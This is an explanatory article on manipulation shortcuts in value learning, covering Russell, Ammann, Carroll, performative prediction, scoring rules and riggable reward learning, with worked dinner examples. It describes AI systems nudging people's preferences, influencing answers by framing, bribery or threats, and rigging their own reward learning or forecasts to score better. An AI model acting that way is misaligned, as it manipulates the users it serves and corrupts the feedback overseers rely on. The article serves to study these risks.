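# Manipulation shortcuts in value learning: how making people more predictable can reduce uncertainty about their preferences

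## Value learning and the worry about more predictable people

Value learning is an area of artificial intelligence research on systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, answers or feedback, and then act on those inferences. A film recommender does a crude version of this when it uses what someone watched last month to guess what they want to watch tonight. People's wants change, partly in response to the systems around them. A system that is unsure what someone wants can therefore become more certain either by learning more about the person or by changing them so that their wants are easier to predict.

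Nora Ammann, who writes on AI safety, gives an example in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, part of a 2023 series of essays. An AI assistant is scored on how well it guesses what she would like to eat. As long as she sometimes fancies a dish she has never tried, it will sometimes guess wrong. If her taste narrows until she always asks for burger and fries, its score goes up, even though it has learned nothing about her original, more adventurous tastes. Ammann stresses that this requires no malice. Lowering uncertainty about a person's preferences by changing the person instead of learning about them can be called a manipulation shortcut.

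### What a value learner tries to find out

A reward function assigns a number to what a system does or brings about, and the system's training or planning aims for a high total. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) calls it a meticulous description of some combination of goals. Writing a reward function that captures what people mean is hard. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot repeatedly dumps out and cleans up the same dirt.

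Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote that paper, sees this difficulty as a reason to abandon fixed objectives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective will take pre-emptive steps to secure it, such as acquiring resources and fending off interference. He wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and which treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence of them. The uncertainty is meant to make the machines safer. In the basic model, a robot that may be wrong about what a person wants loses nothing by letting that person switch it off, because it learns about the person's preferences from that decision.

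The uncertainty has a precise form. Let θ, the preference parameter, stand for what the person wants, so that the reward function gives different scores for different values of θ. The system starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible θ. After each observation it computes a posterior, the revised probabilities. Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains, in bits:

H = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

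Suppose an assistant thinks a person's favourite dinner is equally likely to be a burger, ramen, curry or salad. The entropy of this belief is two bits. Suppose also that people order their favourite 70% of the time and each of the other three dishes 10% of the time. The person orders a burger. Because the priors were equal, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.7 for the burger and 0.1 for each of the others, and the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. More burger orders would bring it closer to zero, which represents complete certainty.

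Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this kind of inference as a two-party game, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which is now usually called an assistance game. It is "inverse" because the robot infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. The initial state of the world, s, and the preference parameter, θ, are drawn at random. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only the prior over it. At each step, both observe the state and act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning and the human gains by teaching, though the objective has no explicit term for either. A robot that works out that its owner wants coffee in the morning gets better at earning reward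 on the owner's behalf, but does not start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ.

The paper defines θ as a "static" parameter. Its transition rule, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), updates the state at every step but does not change θ. The manipulation shortcut therefore does not exist in the game, because the robot cannot change what the person wants and any lasting gain in certainty must come from evidence.

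Real people come with no such guarantee. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that they could not: people keep running into situations they have never considered, and to have any attitude towards them they must form values they did not hold before. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write this possibility into the mathematics. Their transition rule, T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), generates the person's next preferences along with the next state of the world. The system's action aₜ is now among the things that determine what the person will want. Starting from θ₀, the preferences before the system does anything, its first action can help produce a different θ₁, and so on to θₜ. (In this model θ takes in beliefs and emotions as well as tastes, in short anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens.)

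Watching behaviour will not reliably reveal when such a change has occurred. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommender systems, revives a point that the economist Amartya Sen made in the 1970s, that observing choices is not enough to establish preferences and one also needs other sources such as introspection and discussion. The problem is worse for recommenders because they rely on signals like watch time, which barely count as choices. If a user clicks more often than last year, the recommender may have learned the user's taste, or the user may have acquired a taste for what the recommender shows. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, conclude that it is "impossible" to know whether such a system is doing a really good job or has altered its users so that it appears to. That is too strong if somebody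 can compare users with similar people who never used the system, but it seems about right for an observer who has only the system's own logs.

### Russell, Yudkowsky and Ammann

The best-known statement of the concern is in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell considers the algorithms that select content on social media, which typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they are shown. He argues that making users more predictable by changing their preferences achieves this better than showing them what they already like, because the algorithm can then select items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in their clicks, and he lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Ashton and Franklin take as their starting point a line in which Russell treats the user's mind as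 the environment that the algorithm learns to alter to earn more reward.

Russell presents this as a description of systems already in use, which is a factual claim that the logic alone cannot establish. The logic holds only for an algorithm that plans ahead. Changing somebody takes time and may reduce clicks today, so it helps the algorithm only if next month's clicks also count toward its objective. Russell states this condition in a later essay, where he writes that the algorithms learn to make people more predictable "in pursuit of their long-term objective".

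In a 2023 podcast interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to prefer things that meet its definition of "human" but never appeared in its training data and are much easier to predict. He compared this to people's taste for ice cream, which suits the appetites that evolution shaped for honey, ripe fruit and fatty meat better than anything in the ancestral environment did. Yudkowsky called his suggestion a very unreliable wild guess. Unlike Russell's algorithm, which changes living people because doing so raises a score, Yudkowsky's system might want the world to contain simpler stand-ins instead of us.

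Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that trained systems do not optimise for long-term prediction by making prediction easier. He gave the example of human vision: nobody sits in a dark room to improve the accuracy of their visual cortex, although a dark room is about as predictable as a view can get. This is a fair answer to the claim that training on prediction produces a desire to predict well. Yudkowsky's claim was slightly different, that the system might like *objects* that happen to be easy to predict. The dark room is weaker evidence against that claim, and neither man offered an experiment.

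Ammann's argument comes closest to describing the assistants and recommenders that people already use. It starts from performative prediction, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes as the situation where deploying a model influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A weak predictor has to take its data as given, so the patterns in past data limit its accuracy, but a predictor with enough power over its subjects can improve its accuracy by, in effect, choosing which future to bring about and then predicting that one.

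Ammann's essay adds that a platform profits from behaviour it can predict, for instance by selling advertising based on it, so its power over users will tend to make them more predictable. When platforms predict what people want, Ammann expects pressure towards "simplification, homogenisation, and/or polarisation" of their values. She considers such change illegitimate because the people undergoing it have little chance to steer or correct it. The pressure could reach further with personal assistants than with a video feed, since nobody can fully specify what they want across all of life and an assistant has to keep guessing.

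### Predictable, satisfied, alike

Discussions of predictability group together several changes that can occur separately. Russell describes two of them in his essay. He writes that present-day algorithms make people more predictable, and a few pages later he lists as an open problem how to keep AI systems from changing preferences "to make them easier to satisfy".

A person becomes easier to predict when there is less uncertainty about their choices or about the preferences behind them. These two uncertainties can differ. A diner might draw one of four dishes out of a hat every evening and like choosing that way. An assistant can know this preference perfectly, so that the entropy of θ is zero, and still face two bits of uncertainty about tonight's dinner. Only a change in the diner, not more learning, will reduce that uncertainty. Ammann's assistant is in roughly the same position with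 an owner who enjoys novelty.

Satisfaction is how highly people rate what they get. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may find that soothing her worries about health works better than continually encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied. She may also be more predictable, but the example doesn't require it. Someone who had come to like everything would be easy to satisfy even if their orders were erratic. A commenter on Ammann's essay, one of the researchers behind a 2022 paper on penalising preference shifts in recommender systems, argues more generally that an algorithm could benefit from making people's values *less* predictable, provided that the values kept changing within a region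 where almost any action earned a high reward.

The reverse case undermines Russell's wording, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but useless to an algorithm that maximises clicks. Such an algorithm gains from users who reliably click, and predictability helps it only as far as it leads to more clicks. An assistant scored on accurate guessing, like the one in the burger example, is different because its score comes close to measuring predictability itself.

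People's wants can become simpler without becoming more alike. An assistant could narrow one customer to burgers and another to lentil soup, leaving each with simpler wants but the two as different as ever. A town could also converge on a shared love of surprise, making its residents alike but hard to predict. Ammann's burger example is about simplification within one person, but the studies she cites are about popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular, which reduces the diversity of what they recommend. These studies are evidence of sameness across users, primarily in what the platform shows them, and not evidence that anyone's wants have become simpler.

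Some feared changes do not involve making people simpler, happier or more alike. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems that learn individual preferences might gradually shift them in commercially or politically valuable directions. A seller, for example, may only want customers to prefer the expensive brand.

### Influence that pays and influence that merely happens

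The same commenter's main objection was that most recommenders are myopic, meaning that they pick the single item a user is most likely to engage with right now, without considering what the user will be like next week. Such a system may well homogenise its users, much as television changed how people consume information, but its objective doesn't reward it for doing so. The commenter calls this an accidental side effect, as distinct from incentivised influence, in which a system that optimises over many steps can score well by changing people.

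Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence exactly. Their baseline is how a person's preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing (the natural preference shift). A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences the person if it leads to a different distribution over sequences of preferences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on than the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if *every* policy that is optimal under it influences the person. The definition applies to the objective, so a particular trained system may fail to find the influence that its objective rewards. The definition also doesn't specify the direction of the change, which could make the person's wants richer or poorer.

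The definition is broad. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender looks only one step ahead, so its best choice is clickbait, which earns more immediate reward. The user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later reward. The paper counts this as influence that is optimal at the shortest possible horizon, even though the recommender gains nothing from the disillusionment. A narrower test is whether the action would still be best if it left the person's preferences unchanged. Clickbait would still be best, so the change in the user is a side effect.

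Ammann's assistant could fall on either side of that line. If it is scored over the coming year, it may push burgers because a narrower palate will make later guesses easier, and the objective rewards this influence. If it is scored one meal at a time, it may still suggest burgers most evenings simply because the diner usually likes them, and habit may narrow the diner's palate to the same point. Removing the incentive to influence the diner would fix the first assistant but have no effect on the second.

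*Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows for both routes when it says that interaction can alter what people want "intentionally or as a byproduct of optimization". Ashton and Franklin write that the changes are often unintended but still favour the system's owners, who do better with more predictable users. Ammann made a similar point in her reply to the commenter. She largely agreed about myopic recommenders and conceded that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction together with the economic logic around it, but she held that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the optimiser. A company might test several myopic recommenders and keep whichever earns the most over a year. None of the recommenders has an incentive to change its users, but the company may still end up running the one that changes them most profitably.

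## How changing a person lowers uncertainty, and which objectives reward it

In the earlier dinner example, an assistant has to choose someone's meal. It thinks the diner's favourite is equally likely to be burger, ramen, curry or salad, so it has two bits of uncertainty. It can ask questions, which the diner answers truthfully. Asking "Is it burger or ramen?" rules out two dishes whatever the answer, which leaves one bit. By asking about one of the two remaining dishes, the assistant learns the favourite.

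The assistant can also work on the diner. Say that a month of burger adverts and burger discounts turns any other favourite into burger with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves it alone. The diner preferred burgers to begin with in a quarter of cases, and this nudge converts 80% of the rest. The probability that the favourite is now burger is therefore 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.85, and each of the other dishes keeps 0.05. The entropy is:

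H = −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.85 bits

(The probability and the entropy both round to 0.85 by coincidence.) The nudge has removed more uncertainty than a question would, but the assistant has learned nothing about this diner. Its uncertainty about what the diner liked a month ago is still two bits.

The nudge has also destroyed most of the evidence about the diner's original favourite. Even if the assistant could read the present favourite perfectly, it would usually see "burger", and it could not tell whether the diner had always preferred burgers or had switched because of the nudge. Of the 0.85 bits in the present favourite, about 0.54 reflect only whether the nudge worked, so a perfect observation reveals just 0.31 bits about the original favourite.

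To put this generally, let h be the history of everything the assistant has done and observed. Averaged over the possible histories, the uncertainty about the original favourite θ₀ is:

H(θ₀ | h) = H(θ₀) − I(θ₀; h)

The last term is the mutual information, meaning how much the history reveals about θ₀ on average. Nothing the assistant does can alter H(θ₀), because θ₀ was settled before it acted. Its only way to lower the left-hand side is to collect evidence. The same equation holds for the favourite at a later time t:

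H(θₜ | h) = H(θₜ) − I(θₜ; h)

Here the assistant can change both terms on the right-hand side. Asking a question leaves H(θₜ) at two bits and raises the information to one bit, while the nudge lowers H(θₜ) to 0.85 bits and leaves the information at zero. An engineer who monitors only the assistant's remaining uncertainty about the current favourite would see good progress in both cases.

### When the nudge pays

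An assistant has a reason to lower uncertainty only if its objective rewards doing so. Suppose the assistant serves one dinner and receives a reward of 1 if the dish is the diner's current favourite and 0 otherwise. Each question reduces the reward by c, perhaps because questions annoy people, and the nudge carries no penalty. Asking two questions gives an expected reward of 1 − 2c, while nudging and serving a burger gives 0.85, so nudging is better when c > 0.075.

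The assistant can also combine the two. After the nudge, it can ask "Is it burger?" and be done 85% of the time. If the answer is no, separating the other three dishes takes another 5/3 questions on average, so the whole plan needs an average of 1 + 0.15 × 5/3 = 1.25 questions instead of two. It earns 1 − 1.25c, which is more than honest asking earns whenever c is above zero.

| Plan | Score uses the current favourite | Score uses the original favourite |
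|---|---|---|
| Serve any dish without asking | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ask two questions, then serve | 1 − 2c | 1 − 2c |
| Nudge, then serve burger | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Nudge, ask until sure, serve the answer | 1 − 1.25c | 0.40 − 1.25c |

If the nudge is free, leaving the diner alone is never the best plan in the middle column. When c is below 0.12, the assistant does best to nudge and then ask, and above that it does best to nudge without asking. If nudging carries a penalty of k, it is still worthwhile for c below 0.12 whenever k is less than 0.75c. A longer relationship doesn't remove the incentive to nudge. Over many dinners, the harm from guessing wrong 15% of the time adds up, so nudging without asking becomes less attractive, but nudging before asking still saves three quarters of a question.

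In the right-hand column the nudge never wins. The 0.40 there is the chance that the present favourite is also the original one: 0.25 for people who preferred burgers all along, plus 0.15 for people on whom the nudge failed. No cleverer plan can rescue it, and the proof is short. The nudge works like a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. On heads the diner will answer every later question as a burger lover would, and on tails the diner answers as before. An assistant that leaves the diner alone can flip such a coin privately, pretend on heads that it heard a burger lover's answers, and ask its real questions on tails. Its dinners match the original favourite exactly as often as the nudging assistant's do, and it pays for no more questions. So for every plan with a nudge there is one without that earns at least as much. (Scoring by the original favourite has a price of its own, since it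 holds people to tastes they may have good reasons to drop.)

### Paying for information, charging for questions

A designer who wants the assistant to learn might add a bonus for every bit of uncertainty it removes. Whether this is safe depends on which uncertainty the bonus measures. If it rewards reducing uncertainty about the diner's current favourite, the nudge scores 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits, more than the 1 bit from a single question. If it rewards information about the original favourite, I(θ₀; h), the nudge scores zero.

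Another version rewards information about the current favourite, I(θₜ; h). This seems to discourage the nudge, which earns nothing by itself and leaves only 0.85 bits to learn afterwards, but it can reward making people less predictable. An assistant that can steer tastes could scramble the diner's preferences every month and then ask again, with two new bits to learn each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier work by Cakmak and Lopes in which a teacher picks examples to minimise a learner's uncertainty about a reward function. That was harmless because the reward function stayed the same.

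Another common-sense design tells the assistant to ask when it is unsure, say whenever its best guess has a probability below 0.8. After the nudge the best guess has a probability of 0.85, so the rule never triggers. If the assistant follows the rule mechanically and habit has done the narrowing, the lost questions are a side effect. If it plans ahead and pays for each question, the table shows that it has a reason to bring this about. More is at stake than dinner, because Russell's case for machines that are uncertain about human preferences rests on the idea that they will defer to people while they remain unsure. A machine that has narrowed someone's wants has less reason to check with them, and its confidence will be accurate. (If the designer treats the diner's answer as the very definition of what the diner wants, the assistant may gain by influencing the answer alone, which makes the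 learning process riggable.)

### Predictions that change what they predict

An objective that rewards accurate prediction comes closest to rewarding predictability itself. Economists knew long before machine learning that a published forecast can alter what it forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that this effect makes economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps, because then at least one forecast will match the outcome it produces.

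Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Let m be a predictive model and D(m) the distribution of behaviour that results when a company deploys it. Risk(m, D) is the model's average error on a distribution D. The error that the company will actually see is the performative risk, Risk(m, D(m)), in which the model appears twice. If m₀ is whatever the company used before, then:

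Risk(m, D(m)) = Risk(m, D(m₀)) + [Risk(m, D(m)) − Risk(m, D(m₀))]

This is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, but it separates two ways to predict well. Learning lowers the first term by fitting the model to people as they currently are. Steering lowers the bracketed term by moving people to where the model makes fewer errors. Suppose an app promotes whichever dish it predicts, and the promotion works like the nudge. Predicting burger is wrong 75% of the time before deployment and 15% of the time after. Since 0.15 = 0.75 + (0.15 − 0.75), steering accounts for all of the improvement.

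Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish two strategies for a company in this position. Ex-ante optimisation picks the model that best fits historical data. Ex-post optimisation picks the model with the lowest error after deployment, which the company can find by running randomised experiments or modelling how people will react. Suppose that promoting salad converts only 40% of the people who prefer another dish, while promoting any other dish converts 80%, and that the company starts with salad. Soon 55% of diners prefer salad and 15% prefer each other dish. A company that retrains on these data finds that salad is still the best prediction, so it keeps promoting salad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable and compare it to an echo chamber, since the data it generates never contradict it. The model is still wrong 45% of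 the time, and a company that experiments would find that promoting burgers lowers the error to 15%.

Both companies narrow their diners' tastes, but only the experimenting company has a reason to pick the dish people are most easily steered towards. Hardt and colleagues observe that ex-post optimisation does at least as well as ex-ante because the firm "can choose to steer the population towards more predictable behavior". The firm's performative power, their term for how far it can change people, limits what it can gain this way. A video platform could steer creators as well as viewers, by rewarding consistency so that the popularity of their videos becomes easier to forecast.

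Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if people react mildly enough to the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how far behaviour shifts per unit of change in the model, β bounds how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error, and γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The condition fails in the dinner app, where a prediction jumps from one dish to another and people follow it, and all four dishes are stable.

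The same problem affects forecasters who report probabilities. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score only by reporting their true beliefs, provided that the report cannot influence the outcome. The logarithmic score, for example, is log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecaster's expected score is minus the entropy, so it is −2 for the original diner and −0.85 for the nudged one. Nudging the diner therefore raises the expected score by 1.15 points, the same gain as under the careless information bonus.

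*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed in a model of yes/no forecasts that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) found that when there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, some scoring rule brings the best-scoring report as close as one likes to a forecast that is still accurate after it is published. No scoring rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes, such as a choice among four dishes.

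A forecaster can score better by influencing a decision, even when nobody's preferences change. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an example in which a decision-maker wants to succeed and chooses between an action that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. An adviser forecasts both and receives the logarithmic score for whichever action the decision-maker takes. If the adviser is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action and the adviser expects a score of −1. If the adviser pretends that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the worse one and the adviser expects about −0.81, because the worse action's outcome is easier to predict.

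None of this shows that an ordinary trained predictor will behave this way. Pope objects that systems trained to predict do not try to make prediction easier. This objection has force for a model that is fitted to past data and then left alone, because training never rewards it for its effect on people. Hudson lists ways such effects could still arise. The model may search over possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Something other than ordinary training, such as competition between companies, may select among models. A model trained only on historical data may keep behaving the same way in a setting where it can influence outcomes. Or developers may come to build powerful models by some other method. The selection route assumes the least about the model, and the company that runs experiments already uses it.

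*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a more deliberate version, in which a platform predicts what its users will do and then pushes them to do it. In its hypothetical example, a ride-sharing platform wants to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurer, and measures risk by how much drivers use the app while driving. The platform gives the insurer predictions for a sample of drivers, then adjusts those drivers' notifications over the following week so that their app use approaches the predicted level. The insurer checks the predictions, finds them highly accurate and buys the scores.

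They work out the effect on the expected squared error, which becomes:

σ̃² + (shift + bias)² + variance

The shift is the average change the platform causes in behaviour, and the bias is the true average without interference minus the model's average prediction. The variance comes from limited training data, and σ̃² is the scatter that remains in people's behaviour after the interference. If the model predicts an average of 12 uses a day and the true average is 10, the bias is −2, and notifications that add two uses a day cancel it. Any increase of less than four uses brings the average closer to the prediction. The platform can also reduce σ̃² by making drivers act more alike.

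This objective rewards agreement with a prediction the platform has already made, which can be worse than rewarding simplicity. Drivers with high predicted risk become more dangerous, the opposite of what the insurer wants. Shmueli and Tafti add that the apparent accuracy may vanish once the insurer uses the scores on drivers the platform isn't pushing. They argue that platforms have the incentive and the means to push people toward their predictions, but claim no evidence that any platform does.

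### Satisfaction over time

Other objectives reward total satisfaction. Under what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward objective, the system scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment and maximises the total. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state when they click.

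In their example, Bob doesn't want his recommender to show him conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 by his current preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. Changing Bob is a loss for a system that optimises only one step ahead. It becomes a net gain from the third step onwards, so a system that optimises over at least that many steps will always choose it.

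They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which the person has two possible sets of preferences and some action irreversibly changes the first into the second. If some policy can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can without it, a long enough horizon creates an influence incentive. This is because the lasting gain eventually outweighs any reward lost in making the change.

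This theorem does not involve uncertainty. An assistant might know for certain that a diner's favourite food is lobster, which the kitchen can get only one evening in three. The assistant would still gain by changing the diner's favourite to burgers. Asking better questions or modelling the diner more accurately would not remove that incentive.

Better knowledge of users can even leave them worse off when a system is rewarded for engagement instead of enjoyment. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos each day and receives a reward of 1 if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video relate to what the user enjoys and five to tricks such as cliff-hangers. A video that matches a user's weakness for tricks is as likely to keep them watching as one that matches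 their tastes, but only the match in tastes benefits them. The simulated users never change. A system that knew everything about them got them to finish the video about 77% of the time, against about 46% for a system that always picked the video they would like most. Compared with spending the time on something else, users were about 2.4 points worse off with the first system and about 3 points better off with the second. A recommender that began by knowing only users' preferences treated them better at the start and worse as it learned their weaknesses.

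Gorman and Armstrong also argue that learning what people want teaches a system how they will react, and so how to influence them. This makes the contrast between questions and nudges less clear, because an assistant that has asked the diner many honest questions may know which advert would sway them.

### Why the assistance game escapes

The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needs no information bonus, because the shared reward already makes teaching and learning worthwhile. In one of their examples, a person gives a robot a demonstration on a grid with two good spots. An expert who goes straight to the best spot and stays there teaches the robot little beyond the value of that spot, while a person who sets out to teach visits both and so lowers the robot's uncertainty by informing it more fully about what they value.

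The game holds preferences fixed and scores every action by those same preferences. The second feature alone would be enough to protect against manipulation. If people change but the score still uses θ₀, the nudge earns nothing, as in the right-hand column of the dinner example's table. The middle column applies if the score uses their changed preferences instead.

The case is different when a robot assumes that people's preferences are fixed but they actually change. The robot will not plan to nudge anyone's preferences, because it assumes this is impossible. But if burgers become a habit for other reasons, perhaps because the robot served so many, it will take each new burger order as evidence that the diner always preferred them, and will become certain of the wrong original favourite.

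### Fewer wants and the same wants

A company with many customers faces uncertainty of two kinds. Suppose Ann chooses evenly between dishes A and B, and Ben between C and D. Someone who sees an order without knowing who placed it faces four equally likely dishes, or two bits. This divides exactly:

H(choice) = H(choice | person) + I(choice; person)

The first part is the average uncertainty that remains once we know who is ordering. It is one bit, because Ann and Ben each still choose between two dishes. The second part is how much an order reveals about who placed it. This is also one bit, because only Ann orders A or B and only Ben orders C or D.

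Simplification removes the within-person part of the uncertainty. If Ann now always orders A and Ben always orders C, one bit remains, and all of it comes from the difference between them. Homogenisation removes the between-person part. If both choose evenly between A and B, you can no longer tell from an order who placed it, but each of them is as hard to predict as before. The total falls from two bits to one in both cases, so you can't tell from sales figures for the whole restaurant which has happened.

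How much each change helps depends on the predictor. A personal assistant chooses dinner for a known person, so it faces only the within-person uncertainty and gains nothing directly from making Ann more like Ben. A restaurant that prints one menu for everybody faces the full two bits and gains from both changes, as does a recommender that has no data on a new customer. Personalisation therefore weakens the incentive to make people alike, but not the incentive to simplify each person.

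Polarisation, the third change on Ammann's list, lowers the within-person part and raises the between-person part. If Ann and Ben both start by choosing evenly among all four dishes, the within-person part is two bits and the between-person part is zero. If Ann ends up ordering only A and Ben only D, the within-person part is zero and the between-person part is one bit. An assistant that knows them can now predict both perfectly, even though they have less in common than before.

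### People who are unpredictable but easy to please

Micah Carroll, lead author on the paper with the conspiracy example, was the commenter who told Ammann that a system could gain from unpredictable people if almost anything pleases them. His Alignment Forum page, *All of micahcarroll's Comments + Replies*, lists the comment.

We can test this with a diner who enjoys everything. Each evening this diner's favourite is drawn at random from the four dishes and scores 1, while the others score 0.9. An assistant that serves whatever is available earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925 on average. That beats the 0.85 it earns from the diner it has converted to burgers, even though there are two bits of uncertainty about the easy-going diner's favourite every night. Carroll is therefore right if the objective is satisfaction, but wrong if the assistant's score depends on naming tonight's favourite,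 because it succeeds with the easy-going diner 25% of the time and with the convert 85% of the time.

The example also shows why entropy is an imperfect guide to what a system gains. A system rewarded for the diner's satisfaction loses reward when it doesn't know the favourite dish. This loss is 0.75 for the original diner, 0.15 for the convert and 0.075 for the easy-going diner. The assistant can reduce it by asking questions, or by changing the person so that the right dish is obvious or wrong dishes are harmless. Of these two changes, only the first makes the person more predictable, but both leave the assistant with little reason to ask anything.

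Carroll has two further objections to explaining the problem with performative prediction. First, the framework models only one step ahead, whereas changing somebody's values takes many, and reinforcement learning over many steps already accounts for how people adapt. Second, the framework suggests that greedy firms are the cause. He argues that even a completely benevolent firm would have to specify which changes in people are acceptable, and that if it got this wrong, its systems could learn to change people in ways nobody intended. The dinner example supports his argument, since nothing in the middle column of the table depends on a profit motive.

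Part of the pressure towards predictability is commercial. In her replies under *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann does not find this very reassuring, because she thinks it is extremely hard to keep AI models from being used commercially. She also describes a more distant possibility, in which AI systems run so much of the economy that the economy as a whole pushes people towards predictability, even though no individual system aims to do so.

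How much a company gains from predictable users depends on what it sells. A platform that sells forecasts of its users to insurers or advertisers, like the one in Shmueli and Tafti's scenario, earns more when those users become easier to predict. A subscription service earns more when customers are content to stay, so the diner who enjoys everything would be its ideal customer. Advertising falls between the two, because advertisers pay both for forecasts of who will buy and for the clicks themselves.

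## Learning processes that the learner can steer

An assistant that learns by asking questions may be able to steer what it learns by influencing a person's answers, without changing what the person wants. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes several ways to do this. The system could ask a question when the person is tired, or ask a leading question. It could also choose how to frame a dilemma, since people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards someone and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the cases are formally similar. In the extreme, it could bribe or threaten the person.

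Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) made this worry precise in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. "Online" means that the system acts to maximise its reward function while still learning it, so it can also optimise the human feedback it learns from.

Let a history h be the complete record of the system's actions and observations. A reward-learning process is a rule, chosen by the designer, that gives each candidate reward function R a probability once the history is complete: P(R | h). The value of a policy π is the expected reward according to whatever the system ends up concluding:

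V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

The policy affects the history, which in this formula determines both what the system achieved, R(h), and which reward function scores it, P(R | h). A system can therefore raise its value by doing better or by arriving at a reward function that gives higher scores. The definition is loose enough to count a system that writes down its own reward function as "learning" it.

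### Asking the mother or the father

The paper's running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, asks one parent which to become, and treats the first answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what it believes about its parents before asking.

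| The child's prior belief | Chance of concluding "banker" by asking the mother | Chance of concluding "banker" by asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

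A process is unriggable if its average conclusion is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. This average is a weighted mixture of reward functions, so an even chance of either career gives ½R_B + ½R_D, where R_B is the banker function and R_D the doctor function. In the bottom row, the average depends entirely on which parent the child asks, so the child picks its own career by choosing to ask the mother. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* points out that an agent also chooses its own reward function if it can trick or coerce a single person into saying "yes" or "no" and the answer settles that function.

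A process is uninfluenceable if its conclusion depends only on facts outside the learner's control. Formally, there must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that links each possible world μ to reward functions, such that:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Learning about the reward function then just means learning which world the learner is in. The top row meets this condition because there are only two possible worlds and asking either parent reveals which is real.

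The middle row fails it because the fixed rule would have to assign two different functions to the same world. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain that it should be a banker. This world is consistent with her answer, so the rule must assign the banker function to it. If the child asks the father instead, the same reasoning requires the rule to assign the doctor function to this world.

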